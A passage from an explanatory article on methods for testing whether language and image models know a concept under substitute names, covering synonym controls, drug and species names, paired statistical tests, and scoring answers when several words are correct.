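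But "Welsh springer spaniel" also passed as a synonym for "English springer", although it is a different breed. The English breed was among the top five guesses for 72.5 percent of the pictures produced by "Welsh springer spaniel", but was the top guess for only 2.5 percent. Counting only the top guess would be too strict, because "cassette player" was the top guess for just 5.4 percent of the pictures produced by "cassette player" itself.

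This check is also circular if the aim is to find out which words a model knows. A generator that has never learned a true synonym will draw the wrong thing, and the tester will then discard a word that would have shown what the model doesn't know. Testers can more safely judge whether words mean the same thing by using the definition, reference works or people who know the subject instead of the model under test.

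### Controls

A substitute may improve the result just because it is a common word. To check, a tester can try an unrelated word that is equally common. This check matters most when the model has to produce the word, because the output layer can give common words a higher probability whatever the question. If a definition of datura raises the probability of "datura" no more than it raises the probability of an unrelated, equally common word, the model has not linked the definition to the name.

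Pseudowords show how much a model can do without the real name. If a prompt asks for "a photo of a flower" followed by an invented name and the model draws a white, trumpet-shaped flower, it does not need the real name to draw one. Pseudowords should have as many tokens as the real words, since a word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), which tests how models and people apply new names to unfamiliar objects, used GPT-4o to invent words and kept only those with three tokens.

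Roth and colleagues used nonsense to show that one apparent benefit of meaning was mostly something else. They worked with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to score how well a text matches an image. To classify an image x, CLIP compares it with a prompt for each candidate name c and picks the best match:

answer = the c for which similarity(x, "a photo of a c") is highest

Other researchers had improved CLIP's results by adding descriptions from a language model, such as "which has a round shape" for a waffle, and averaging the scores over several descriptions. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters. Average accuracy on eight tests was 57.34 percent with the plain prompt, 58.56 percent with the descriptions and 58.57 percent with the random text. They concluded that most of the benefit came from averaging over several prompts. A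 tester who tries five prompts with the substitute and one with the usual word could see a similar gain.

Some of the substitutes should be rarer than the usual word. A model may fail to draw a thorn apple because the name is rare or because the word "apple" is misleading. "Datura" helps to separate these explanations because it is also rare but doesn't contain "apple". If the model draws the right flower from "datura", the wording of "thorn apple" was probably the obstacle. If it fails, rarity becomes a more likely explanation, although the model may never have learned the name "datura" at all.

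### Scientific and common names of species

Species suit this kind of test because most have both a scientific and a common name. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, gave both to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. On a test with 200 kinds of bird, the larger of two models got 11.1 percent right with scientific names and 59.0 percent with common names. On a test with 810 species of many kinds, the figures were 9.2 and 20.2 percent. Adding descriptions to the scientific names raised accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points on these two tests. *Species196* (2023) also found that common names worked best, on a different set of species.

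The researchers blamed the scarcity of scientific names in the training captions, where they found only 468 of the 810. Missing names can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on another test with 200 birds was 6.9 percent with scientific names and 76.3 percent with common ones, even though 190 of the scientific names occurred in the captions. A name that occurs a few times may still be too rare for the model to learn, or may seldom appear with a picture of the bird.

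Plants were the exception, as scientific names gave higher accuracy than common names on a test with 102 flowers (77.3 versus 73.5 percent). When the researchers used whichever name was more common in LAION for each flower, accuracy rose to 79.0 percent. This suggests that a name's frequency matters more than whether it is in Latin.

### Replacing each name with its commonest synonym

In 2024, Parashar and colleagues extended the idea from species to all kinds of concepts. They asked ChatGPT for common ways of referring to each concept and searched the LAION captions for every name it gave. The search took little computing because the captions took up only about 60 gigabytes, compared with roughly 10 terabytes for the whole LAION-400M collection.

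They used these matches for two purposes, one of which was to estimate how common each concept was. Because a search for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods, they had the language model Llama 2 judge whether each caption's use of the word matched the concept's definition. They chose the definitions by testing them on a small set of examples until more than 85 percent of the captions that passed were relevant. For "samoyed", for instance, they needed the definition of the dog breed, not the Siberian people.

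They also used the counts to choose a substitute. They first removed any synonym that OpenCLIP's text encoder, the part that turns text into numbers, placed closer to another concept in the test than to the original name. For example, ChatGPT had suggested "big cat" for "tiger", which the model could confuse with "tabby cat". They then counted each remaining synonym separately by text search and chose the most common, so "cash machine" became "ATM", which was ten times more frequent.

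The table gives the percentage of images that OpenCLIP classified correctly. The wording around the names was the same throughout.

| Test | Original names | Commonest synonyms, screened | Commonest synonyms, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 varied concepts) | 62.9 | 63.6 | 50.5 |
| Flowers | 68.0 | 76.6 | 45.0 |
| Cars | 79.2 | 82.7 | 59.3 |
| Aircraft | 16.7 | 18.0 | 9.5 |
| Pets | 86.7 | 88.8 | 39.9 |
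| Food | 80.9 | 81.0 | 63.5 |
| Textures | 54.5 | 59.9 | 10.9 |
| Satellite images | 51.5 | 57.5 | not given |
| Mean of the eight | 62.6 | 66.0 | |

The gain was largest on flowers. It was small on ImageNet, perhaps because OpenAI had already spent a year improving those names by hand. Without the screening, synonyms chosen only because they were common did worse than the original names on every test with a reported figure.

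The screening used the text encoder of the model under test, so it removed synonyms that this model confused with other concepts. This is sensible for improving accuracy, but it is a drawback when diagnosing what the model knows, because the results do not show how well the model handles synonyms in general.

These results are weak evidence that substitutes help rare concepts more. Over nine tests (these eight and one with birds), accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points for the rarest fifth of the concepts in each test and by 2.1 points for the rest. But much of the difference comes from the satellite images, where the rarest fifth is only two concepts and the gain was 18 points. Without that test, the average gains are about 2.6 and 2.5 points.

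The thorn apple was one of several concepts that the researchers had DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL draw before and after changing the name. Both models drew a bird with a black back for "bank swallow", but correctly made its back brown for "sand martin". They drew an aircraft with two engines for "BAE 146-200", but gave the same aircraft the correct four for "Avro RJ85". The most common name for an orchid with a distinctive pouch was the scientific one, *Paphiopedilum micranthum*. Given that name, DALL-E 3 drew the flower correctly, while Stable Diffusion XL improved the petals but still left out the pouch.

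Two of these substitutes are not exact synonyms. The Avro RJ85 is a later version of the same aircraft. For "newt", the substitute was "red eft", a name for the young, land-dwelling stage of one American species. The researchers counted the picture as correct if the animal was orange or red, so the word "red" in the substitute revealed the answer. The pictures are also selected examples, so they show that changing the name can help but not how often it does.

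Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how accurate their frequency estimates were, because nobody has labeled the concepts in LAION. Their counts also miss concepts that appear in an image but not in its caption. Their main comparison, between original names and more common ones, did not include rarer synonyms or pseudowords as controls, so it can't show how much of the gain came from frequency and how much from clearer wording.

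### Later results

Later work confirms that the choice of name matters, but a substitute does not always help. *Constrained Prompt Enhancement for Improving Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on flowers changed considerably depending on the synonym used, for example when "campanula" replaced "canterbury bell". Using all the synonyms together worked better than using any single one.

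*SynCLIP* (2026) reports that programs that locate objects in pictures score lower when given synonyms for the objects' usual names. On categories the programs had not been trained to locate, one program's score fell from 37.6 to 28.8 and another's from 41.0 to 31.5. The usual names are everyday words such as "dog" and "bus", so many of the synonyms are probably rarer, which would fit the earlier findings. Training a model on synonyms reduced the loss to 4.4 points.

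Common names still help some newer image generators. *TaxaAdapter* reports that in a test of 500 species, FLUX.1-dev drew a recognizable example of the right species 21.3 percent of the time when given the common name and 12.4 percent when given the full scientific classification. But the classification was a string of seven Latin terms, so the prompt's format may have mattered as much as the rarity of the words.

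When models have to produce a species' name themselves, they can do better with the scientific name than the common one. The models that Rayeed and colleagues tested gave the exact common name for only 3.9 percent of the pictures on average, about a third as often as the scientific name. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because a species often has several common names and an exact match allows only one.

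## Swapping the word in a question and comparing the answers

A tester can put each substitute from a list into the same question and compare the answers, keeping the options and the scoring the same. Each question then serves as its own control, so it doesn't matter that some questions are harder than others. If the tester asked one set of questions about "thorn apple" and another about "datura", any difference might come from the questions instead of the names.

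*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* applies this paired design to 14,672 facts. It takes substitute names from Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from alternative names to the article on the same subject, and uses them to make 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the subject's name. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Changing the name can also correct a wrong answer. Pythia-12B answered that José García Castro plays baseball, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him Pepillo II.

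### Counting the answers that change

The average score can stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The table shows three invented models that each answer 100 questions twice, once with the usual word and once with a substitute.

| | Right with both | Right only with the usual word | Right only with the substitute | Wrong with both | Score with usual word | Score with substitute |
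|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 2 | 2 | 38 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| Model C | 55 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 60 | 70 |

Models A and B have the same scores, but model B's success depended on the name in 30 of the 100 questions. Averages alone don't show this difference, and most of the image-recognition results above are only averages.

The usual statistical test for paired results is McNemar's test, which ignores every question with the same result under both names. Let b be the number of questions that a model gets right only with the usual word, and c the number that it gets right only with the substitute. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the formula as

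χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two names worked equally well, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For model C, b is 5 and c is 15, so χ² is 5.0. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 4 percent of the time, so the substitute probably works better.

For models A and B, χ² is zero. McNemar's test therefore shows whether one name works better overall, but not whether the name affects individual answers. Real results can look like model B's. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), which studies systems where a second language model reworks a first answer, compared two methods that scored 74.7 and 76.3 percent on a set of hard questions. Only the first method got 9 of the questions right, and only the second got 12 others right. McNemar's test found no significant difference (p = 0.66), although the methods differed on 21 questions.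 A tester should therefore report both counts, as *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) does for multiple-choice tests by listing the questions that each method "broke" and "fixed".

Some answers would change even if the tester repeated the question exactly, because the software may pick words at random. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), a study of whether position in a prompt affects a model's answers, measures this noise by rerunning the model. It then uses McNemar's test differently, to check whether answers change more often than they do in the reruns. The same check works for names. If rerunning model B changed the results of only 5 questions in 100, noise would not explain the other 25. The study also uses Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two versions of a question and so suits a tester with several substitutes.

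### How often a new name changes the result

In a preliminary check of Pythia-12B, *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* found that 23.7 percent of question pairs had one right and one wrong answer. The main experiment covered 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Small spelling changes, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", made the least difference. Alternative names and abbreviations changed the result more often, and initialisms such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially difficult. Rewording the questions left the pattern much the same. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

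The researchers also tested whether a model learns facts separately for each name. If it did, only the frequency of the name in the question should predict whether the model answers correctly. But adding the entity's total frequency across all its names often improved the prediction. This suggests that a model can use some, but not all, of what it learns under one name when a question uses another.

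### Brand names and generic names

Drugs suit a paired test because many have both a generic name, such as ibuprofen, and a brand name, such as Advil. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, two collections of medical questions. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

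Automatic replacement caused many errors. Some brand names are ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform". Others refer to a combination of drugs, a veterinary product or a cream, which makes no sense in a question about an intravenous drug. Two physicians therefore reviewed the questions and removed those that the swap had made ambiguous or inconsistent.

Across the two collections, the average score fell for 21 of the 23 models, and the mean change was a loss of about 4 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 90.4 to 87.4 percent and Llama-3-70B from 76.6 to 69.7. In a separate multiple-choice test, the larger models matched brand names to generic names more than 97 percent of the time. They could recognize that two names meant the same drug, but did not always use that knowledge when answering medical questions.

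Gallifant and colleagues compared overall scores and did not count changed answers. On MedQA, GPT-4o's score fell from 341 correct answers to 334. The swap may have made seven right answers wrong and no wrong answers right. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split that uneven would occur less than 2 percent of the time. Or the swap may have made 30 right answers wrong and 23 wrong answers right. That split could easily occur by chance, but it would mean that 53 results depended on the name. Chance is unlikely to explain why nearly every model lost accuracy, but the averages can't be used to tell how many answers the names affected.

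The researchers suggest that the models had memorized test questions. Text from 99 percent of the MedQA test questions and 34 percent of those in MedMCQA appeared in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Two medically fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B lost 14 and 15 points after the swap, while the original model lost 7, which also fits this explanation. But most models lost more on MedMCQA, where a smaller share of the questions appeared in Dolma. A model that has memorized a whole question may still answer it correctly after one name changes. If so, memorization may have made the drop on MedQA smaller instead of causing it.

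The rarity of brand names may also have contributed. In Dolma, the median generic name occurred 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. But swapping brand and generic names changes more than word frequency.

Replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name can also remove a clue. Many generic names have an ending that marks the type of drug, such as "-pril" or "-olol". *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reports that the answers of Ai2's own model, Olmo 3, seemed to depend on these endings for 12 to 18 percent of the drugs tested. For another 51 to 59 percent, the model showed little sign of knowing the particular drug. If such a model answers correctly with the generic name but fails with the brand name, the tester may wrongly conclude that it knows the drug but not the brand, when it may have inferred the answer from the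 ending of the generic name.

A brand name also changes the register, because it may suggest that a patient is asking instead of a doctor. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that models adjust their own vocabulary to the person asking. Among answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5 percent of those to clinicians used the brand name Zoloft, compared with 35.3 percent of those to people asking about themselves. A tester can reduce this problem by stating in both versions who is asking.

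The length of the name may matter too. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* adjusts for length when it compares brand and generic names. Longer names were easier for its models in one set of tests and harder in another, so a tester can't assume shorter substitutes are easier.

### Synonyms for drugs, with and without other facts

A later experiment with drug names measured how often individual answers change. In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to predict whether two drugs interact, then tested it on 556 drug pairs whose interactions were not in the fine-tuning data. For each pair, they replaced both names with up to three synonyms from DrugBank, a drug database, leaving out synonyms that looked too much like the original.

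The model received only the two drug names in one version, and the names plus facts about each drug, such as which enzymes process it and which proteins it acts on, in the other. The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random interacting pair above a random pair with no recorded interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The figures are averages over three training runs.

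| | Names only | Names and facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer with usual names and synonyms | 73.0% | 84.6% |
| Average change in the probability of "yes" | 0.229 | 0.125 |
| AUC with usual names | 0.692 | 0.771 |
| AUC with synonyms | 0.638 | 0.753 |

With names only, the answer changed for 27 percent of the pairs, but the AUC fell by just 0.054, so many of the changes must have offset one another. The model was not very accurate to begin with, so some answers may have changed because it was close to undecided, but the average change of 0.229 in probability is too large for this to explain all of them.

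Liang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the version with facts does not depend on memorized names for its performance, but this doesn't show that the model knows the synonyms. The facts stayed the same when the names changed, so the model could have kept its answer by reading the facts and ignoring the names. Another of their tests supports this reading, because hiding the drug names altogether had little effect for interactions that involve a shared enzyme or transporter. A tester who wants to know whether a model links a substitute to a concept should therefore leave out other information that identifies the concept.

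### Exchanging words between sentences

Many rare words have no good synonym. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests such words by swapping them between two sentences. For example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". A model does well if it assigns higher probabilities to the sensible sentences. A rare word lowers the probability of any sentence it appears in, but each swapped word appears in one sensible and one nonsensical sentence, so its rarity doesn't bias the comparison.

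The researchers tested eight kinds of small language model, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. They grouped words by how often they occurred in the training text, from once to more than 512 times. On tests of meaning like the one above, accuracy fell steadily as words became rarer. Average accuracy was 32 percentage points lower for the rarest group than for the most frequent in the models trained on less text, and 29 points lower in those trained on more. Even so, accuracy for words that had occurred only once stayed above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

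Tests of grammatical agreement gave a different result. These tests compare sentences such as "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyzes". Frequency had no clear relation to accuracy in the models trained on 100 million words (a rank correlation of 0.48, not statistically significant), but it had a strong one in those trained on 10 million words (0.90).

One possible reason is that a model can judge whether a noun and verb agree without knowing the noun. If the plural "s" is a separate token, the model only has to detect that the "s" doesn't fit the verb. To examine this, Algayres and colleagues trained versions of one model that read text as single characters, pieces of words or whole words. The version that read characters did best on the grammar tests, while larger units generally worked better on the tests of meaning.

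Using "daturas" with a plural verb is therefore no evidence that a model knows the plant. The results also show that tokenization can affect a swap. If "thorn apple" and its substitute break into different kinds of pieces, one name may contain familiar parts that the other lacks. The frequency effect may be larger or smaller in bigger models, since the models tested had only around 125 million parameters.

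### Naming what a picture shows

A picture can also introduce a concept without naming it. A tester can then add the name to the question and see whether the answer improves. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* with four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One dataset had pictures of plants and animals, and the other had pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings.

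The researchers first removed questions that any of the models could answer correctly when shown a blank white image. They then checked whether each model recognized what was in the picture. For a plant, they asked whether it was the right species and, separately, whether it was each of three wrong ones. The model passed only if it answered "yes" to the right name and "no" to the others.

If a model passed this check but answered the original question wrongly, the researchers kept the picture and asked again with the name included. For example, "What year was this actor born?" became "What year was Tom Cruise born?" They called the fact "unrecallable" if the model then answered correctly, and "unknown" if it still failed.

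| Share of all questions, across the four models | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reliably recognize the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

The model had the unrecallable facts but did not retrieve them from the picture, even though it could confirm the name of what the picture showed. A pictures-only test would have counted these facts as missing knowledge. But unknown facts were more common in both datasets, so most of the questions that the model failed after recognizing what was pictured were ones it still failed when the researchers supplied the name.

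Vo and colleagues warn that these labels describe results, not causes. A model may pass the recognition check with only a rough idea of the subject, and including the name may not fully separate missing knowledge from failed recall. The category of unrecallable facts also contains answers that changed from wrong to right, while no category contains those that would have changed from right to wrong. Some of the apparent corrections may therefore be noise, and asking every question with and without the name would show how many.

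### What one can infer from a changed answer

A correct answer with a substitute word shows that the model knows the concept, provided that the substitute did not give away the answer and the model did not guess. In the Pepillo II example, "soccer" is a good guess for any athlete with a Spanish-sounding name. Asking about invented athletes with similar names would show how often the model answers "soccer" from the name alone.

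Trying several substitutes also makes a lucky success more likely. On a question with four options, a model that guesses separately for each of three substitutes will get at least one right with a probability of

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

One substitute that works on several questions about the concept is therefore better evidence than one success among many attempts.

Failure with every substitute is weaker evidence. The model may know the concept by a name that the tester didn't try, or all the names may be rare. It may also know the concept but not the particular fact. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared what models know about the conditions a drug treats with what they know about the conditions that make it dangerous to take. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models they tested, accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points on questions about treatment but only 5.0 on questions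 about danger. The drugs' names didn't stop the larger models from improving on treatment, so the names alone can't explain why they improved so little on danger. Before concluding that a concept is missing, a tester should also ask easier questions about it under the same names.

When an answer changes with the name, the model may be relying on what it associates with that name. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested this with 508 questions about scenes in which characters are insincerely polite. The researchers changed the characters' names but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points in four models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while a fifth, specially trained model kept its overall accuracy. The renamed scenes still contained all the information needed to judge the dialogue, so the four models must have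 gained something from the original names.

Names can also suggest wrong answers. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that language models rely too heavily on the names of Chinese drugs to identify their ingredients, and false drug names can reveal similar habits. If a model answers correctly under one name and incorrectly under another, it may have knowledge that it failed to use under the second name, or it may have inferred the right answer from the first name alone.

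A tester can separate these explanations by asking about something that neither name suggests, such as a fact that distinguishes one drug whose generic name ends in "-pril" from the others. If the model answers correctly with the generic name but not with the brand name, it probably knows the drug itself. The tester can then ask whether the two names refer to the same drug. If the model doesn't know that they do, it lacks the link between the brand name and the drug. If it does know, as the larger models usually did in 2024, it doesn't reliably use the link when it answers other questions.

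## Scoring an answer when several words would be right

Changing a drug's name in a question tests whether the model understands the name. When the model has to supply the name, several answers may be right, and a test that accepts only one can understate what the model knows.

### How correct words compete

A model's probabilities add up to one, so every correct word takes probability away from the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, where a surface form is a particular string of text, such as "computer" or "PC". Their example is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options including "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A person chooses from the list, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including unlisted ones such as "bathtub".

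Suppose that a model gives these probabilities, which are invented:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| bathtub | 0.20 |
| tub | 0.15 |
| whirlpool bath | 0.05 |
| puddle | 0.30 |
| anything else | 0.30 |

The model's probabilities for the three names for a bath add up to 0.40, and "puddle" has 0.30, so the model favors a bath over a puddle. A tester who compares only the listed options will miss this, because "whirlpool bath" alone has 0.05. The model's written answers won't show it either if the software always picks the most probable one, which is "puddle".

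A rare name for the correct answer is at the greatest disadvantage. When Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it gave "Canada" the higher probability.

Newer models still divide probability between synonyms. In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) give the example of a text that breaks off after "practice the following sun". A model gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32 percent each. The original text continued with "safety", so ordinary training would lower the probability of "protection" as if it were a wrong answer. Zheng and Shani instead trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with an added reward for the meaning that synonyms share. This raised the probability of both the original words and their synonyms on new text.

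### Correcting for how likely a word was anyway

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no list of synonyms. It divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a domain prompt, a short text that suits the task but leaves out the question:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | domain prompt)

For the water question, the domain prompt was "the answer is:". The score shows how many times more probable the question makes the answer. Suppose that the domain prompt alone gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.005 and "puddle" a probability of 0.10. The scores are then

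whirlpool bath: 0.05 / 0.005 = 10

puddle: 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

The whirlpool bath now wins, because the question raised its probability tenfold and that of the puddle only threefold.

The researchers tested the correction on 16 sets of questions, using eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the model, it gave the best or joint best accuracy on 63 to 87 percent of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy rose from 61.0 to 66.7 percent on CommonsenseQA, the source of the water question, and from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenbookQA, a test of elementary science.

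But accuracy fell from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on ARC Easy, another science test. Many of its correct answers are stock phrases, which are probable even without the question, so the correction lowers their scores. Accuracy also fell from 57.6 to 53.5 percent on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage. The wrong continuations are often odd in themselves, and dividing by the probability after the domain prompt removes that clue.

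The correction also offsets the general advantage of common words, so a better score does not prove that synonyms were competing. To isolate competition, Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, a test about causes and effects. In one item, the model must choose whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. The researchers reversed the sentences, so that the model read each reason first and then predicted the same words, "the bar closed". Different wordings of the reason could no longer compete. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although either would be a good answer. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" had a log probability of about −12 after either time.

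Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main reason for the lower scores without the correction. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 71.9 percent in the original order and 72.7 percent in the reversed order, while the correction raised it to 74.8 percent. Three models did worse after the reversal. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden part of the reversal's benefit, but it is also possible that most of the correction's gain came from offsetting word frequency.

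A very small denominator can make the score misleading. If the question raised the probability of "coffee cup" from 0.00001 to 0.0002, "coffee cup" would score 20 and rank above the whirlpool bath. The correction also penalizes answers that suit many questions, because they are probable before the model reads the question.

The score is most useful as evidence that the model links a description to a word. If a definition of datura makes "datura" hundreds of times more probable but does not do the same for other plant names, the model has probably learned the link, even if "datura" is still too improbable for the model to write.

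### When competition can change a result

A tester can sometimes rule out competition without knowing any synonyms. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, start from the total probability of the listed options, m. The rest, 1 − m, is all that unlisted synonyms could have taken. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading options, competition can't change the winner when

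1 − m < p₁ − p₂

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, still below 0.55. In the invented example above, the two options have 0.30 and 0.05. The remaining 0.65 is larger than the 0.25 gap between them, so competition could change the result, and in that example it does.

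Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models, four of which appear below, on 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Guessing would get 25 percent right. Each prompt began with one worked example. When the options were lettered, the researchers scored only the letters. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Prompt | Average probability on the options | Questions where competition can't matter | Accuracy | Accuracy with the correction |
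|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | Question only | 2.5 | 0.9 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| | Lettered options | 97.9 | 78.3 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3 davinci | Question only | 4.4 | 2.8 | 38.5 | 41.8 |
| | Lettered options | 98.7 | 88.2 | 41.2 | 28.8 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | Question only | 3.4 | 1.1 | 34.2 | 39.9 |
| | Lettered options | 99.4 | 98.3 | 54.3 | 38.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | Question only | 4.9 | 3.8 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
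| | Lettered options | 99.9 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 52.9 |

Showing the options moved nearly all the probability onto them in every model, but it did not always improve accuracy. Accuracy rose sharply in FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were trained to follow instructions. In OPT, which was trained only to predict text, it fell close to the level of guessing. On CommonsenseQA, OPT fell from 57.4 to 18.4 percent, slightly below the 20 percent expected from guessing. A model that puts high probability on the options is therefore answering in the right form, but it can still fail to identify the right option.

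The correction helped all four models when they were given only the question. When they were also given lettered options, the answer was a letter, which has no synonyms to compete with it, and the correction lowered the accuracy of three of the models by 12 to 16 points.

For the highest accuracy, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend lettered options without the correction for models trained to follow instructions, and the question alone with the correction for models trained only to predict text. But a tester who wants to know whether a model can produce a word can't show it the options. With the question alone, competition could be ruled out for fewer than 4 percent of the questions, so the tester needs a way to credit other correct words.

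### Adding up the synonyms

The most direct way is to add the probabilities of all the names for a concept:

S(concept) = Σ P(name | question), summed over its names

The total probability of the listed names can stay the same when a small change to the prompt moves probability from one name to another. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a hypothetical medical case. With one wording of the prompt, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. With another, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total remains 0.60. Dixon also keeps a separate category for answers that match none of the listed phrases. If much of the probability falls in that category, the tester's list is probably missing some names, and a low total is poor evidence that the model lacks the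 concept.

Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a complete list of synonyms is rarely available. An incomplete list lowers the scores of concepts whose names it leaves out, and concepts with many listed names have an advantage. If every phrase received a stray probability of 0.01 regardless of the question, a concept with 20 listed names would start with 0.20 and a concept with two names with 0.02. In the bath example, the bath scores higher than the puddle, but it has three listed names and the puddle has one. If the tester also listed "pool of rainwater" for the puddle, and the model gave it a probability of 0.12, the puddle would score higher, by 0.42 to 0.40.

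The tester should therefore search equally hard for names for each concept and settle the lists before seeing the results. The tester can also use the domain prompt to measure how much of a total comes from the list itself. If the three names for a bath total 0.05 under the domain prompt, the corrected score for the bath is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, compared with 3 for the puddle. A longer list raises both the numerator and the denominator.

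Words that are synonyms in one sentence may not be in another. To build their training data, Zheng and Shani had a language model judge which candidates could replace a word without changing the sentence's meaning. Across 25 sentences containing "safety", the model accepted "security" in 22 but rejected it in the phrase "sun safety". It found no suitable replacement for many specialized terms, such as "insulin", so the sum for those terms includes only the original word.

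Simply adding the probabilities can also count the same probability twice. The probability that an answer starts with "whirlpool" already includes the probability of "whirlpool bath". A tester who lists both must either drop the longer one or count "whirlpool" only when the answer ends there.

Counting only first tokens causes a related error. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) adds up the probabilities of four forms of each word, with and without a capital letter and a leading space, but uses only the first token of each. This works for single-token words, but the score for "thorn apple" would also include the probability of "thorn bush". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) limits variation in word form by formatting every answer the same way, which helps with spaces and capitals but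 not with synonyms.

### Taking the most probable synonym

Another rule gives each concept the score of its most probable name. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, a study of how models represent pictures, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) listed a few synonyms for each concept and kept the highest score, so that a model would get credit for "grey" when the label was "gray".

This rule corrects for a tester who expected the wrong name, but not for competition among correct names. In the bath example, the best name for a bath has a probability of 0.20, so "puddle" still scores higher, at 0.30. Long lists affect this rule less than they affect the sum, because adding an improbable name doesn't change the score. But a longer list is still more likely to include a word that the model favors. It may also include a word that doesn't quite name the concept. If "vehicle" counts as a name for a car, a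 model that can't tell a car from a truck will pass.

A name may also be the most probable because it is common. De Senneville and colleagues built a simplified version of the calculation a model uses to answer questions about pictures. In it, a fixed term made "gray" about 49 times as probable as "silver" before the picture had any influence. They removed the term, much as the domain-conditional correction would. But when any word could be an answer, questions about color then produced words such as "taxi", because the term had also carried information about what kind of word the question called for. They therefore used it to select the 200 most likely words, but not to rank them.

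### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

A tester can avoid writing a list of correct words in advance by asking the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 40 of 100 answers name some kind of bath, the estimated probability of a bath answer is 0.40, whichever words the model used.

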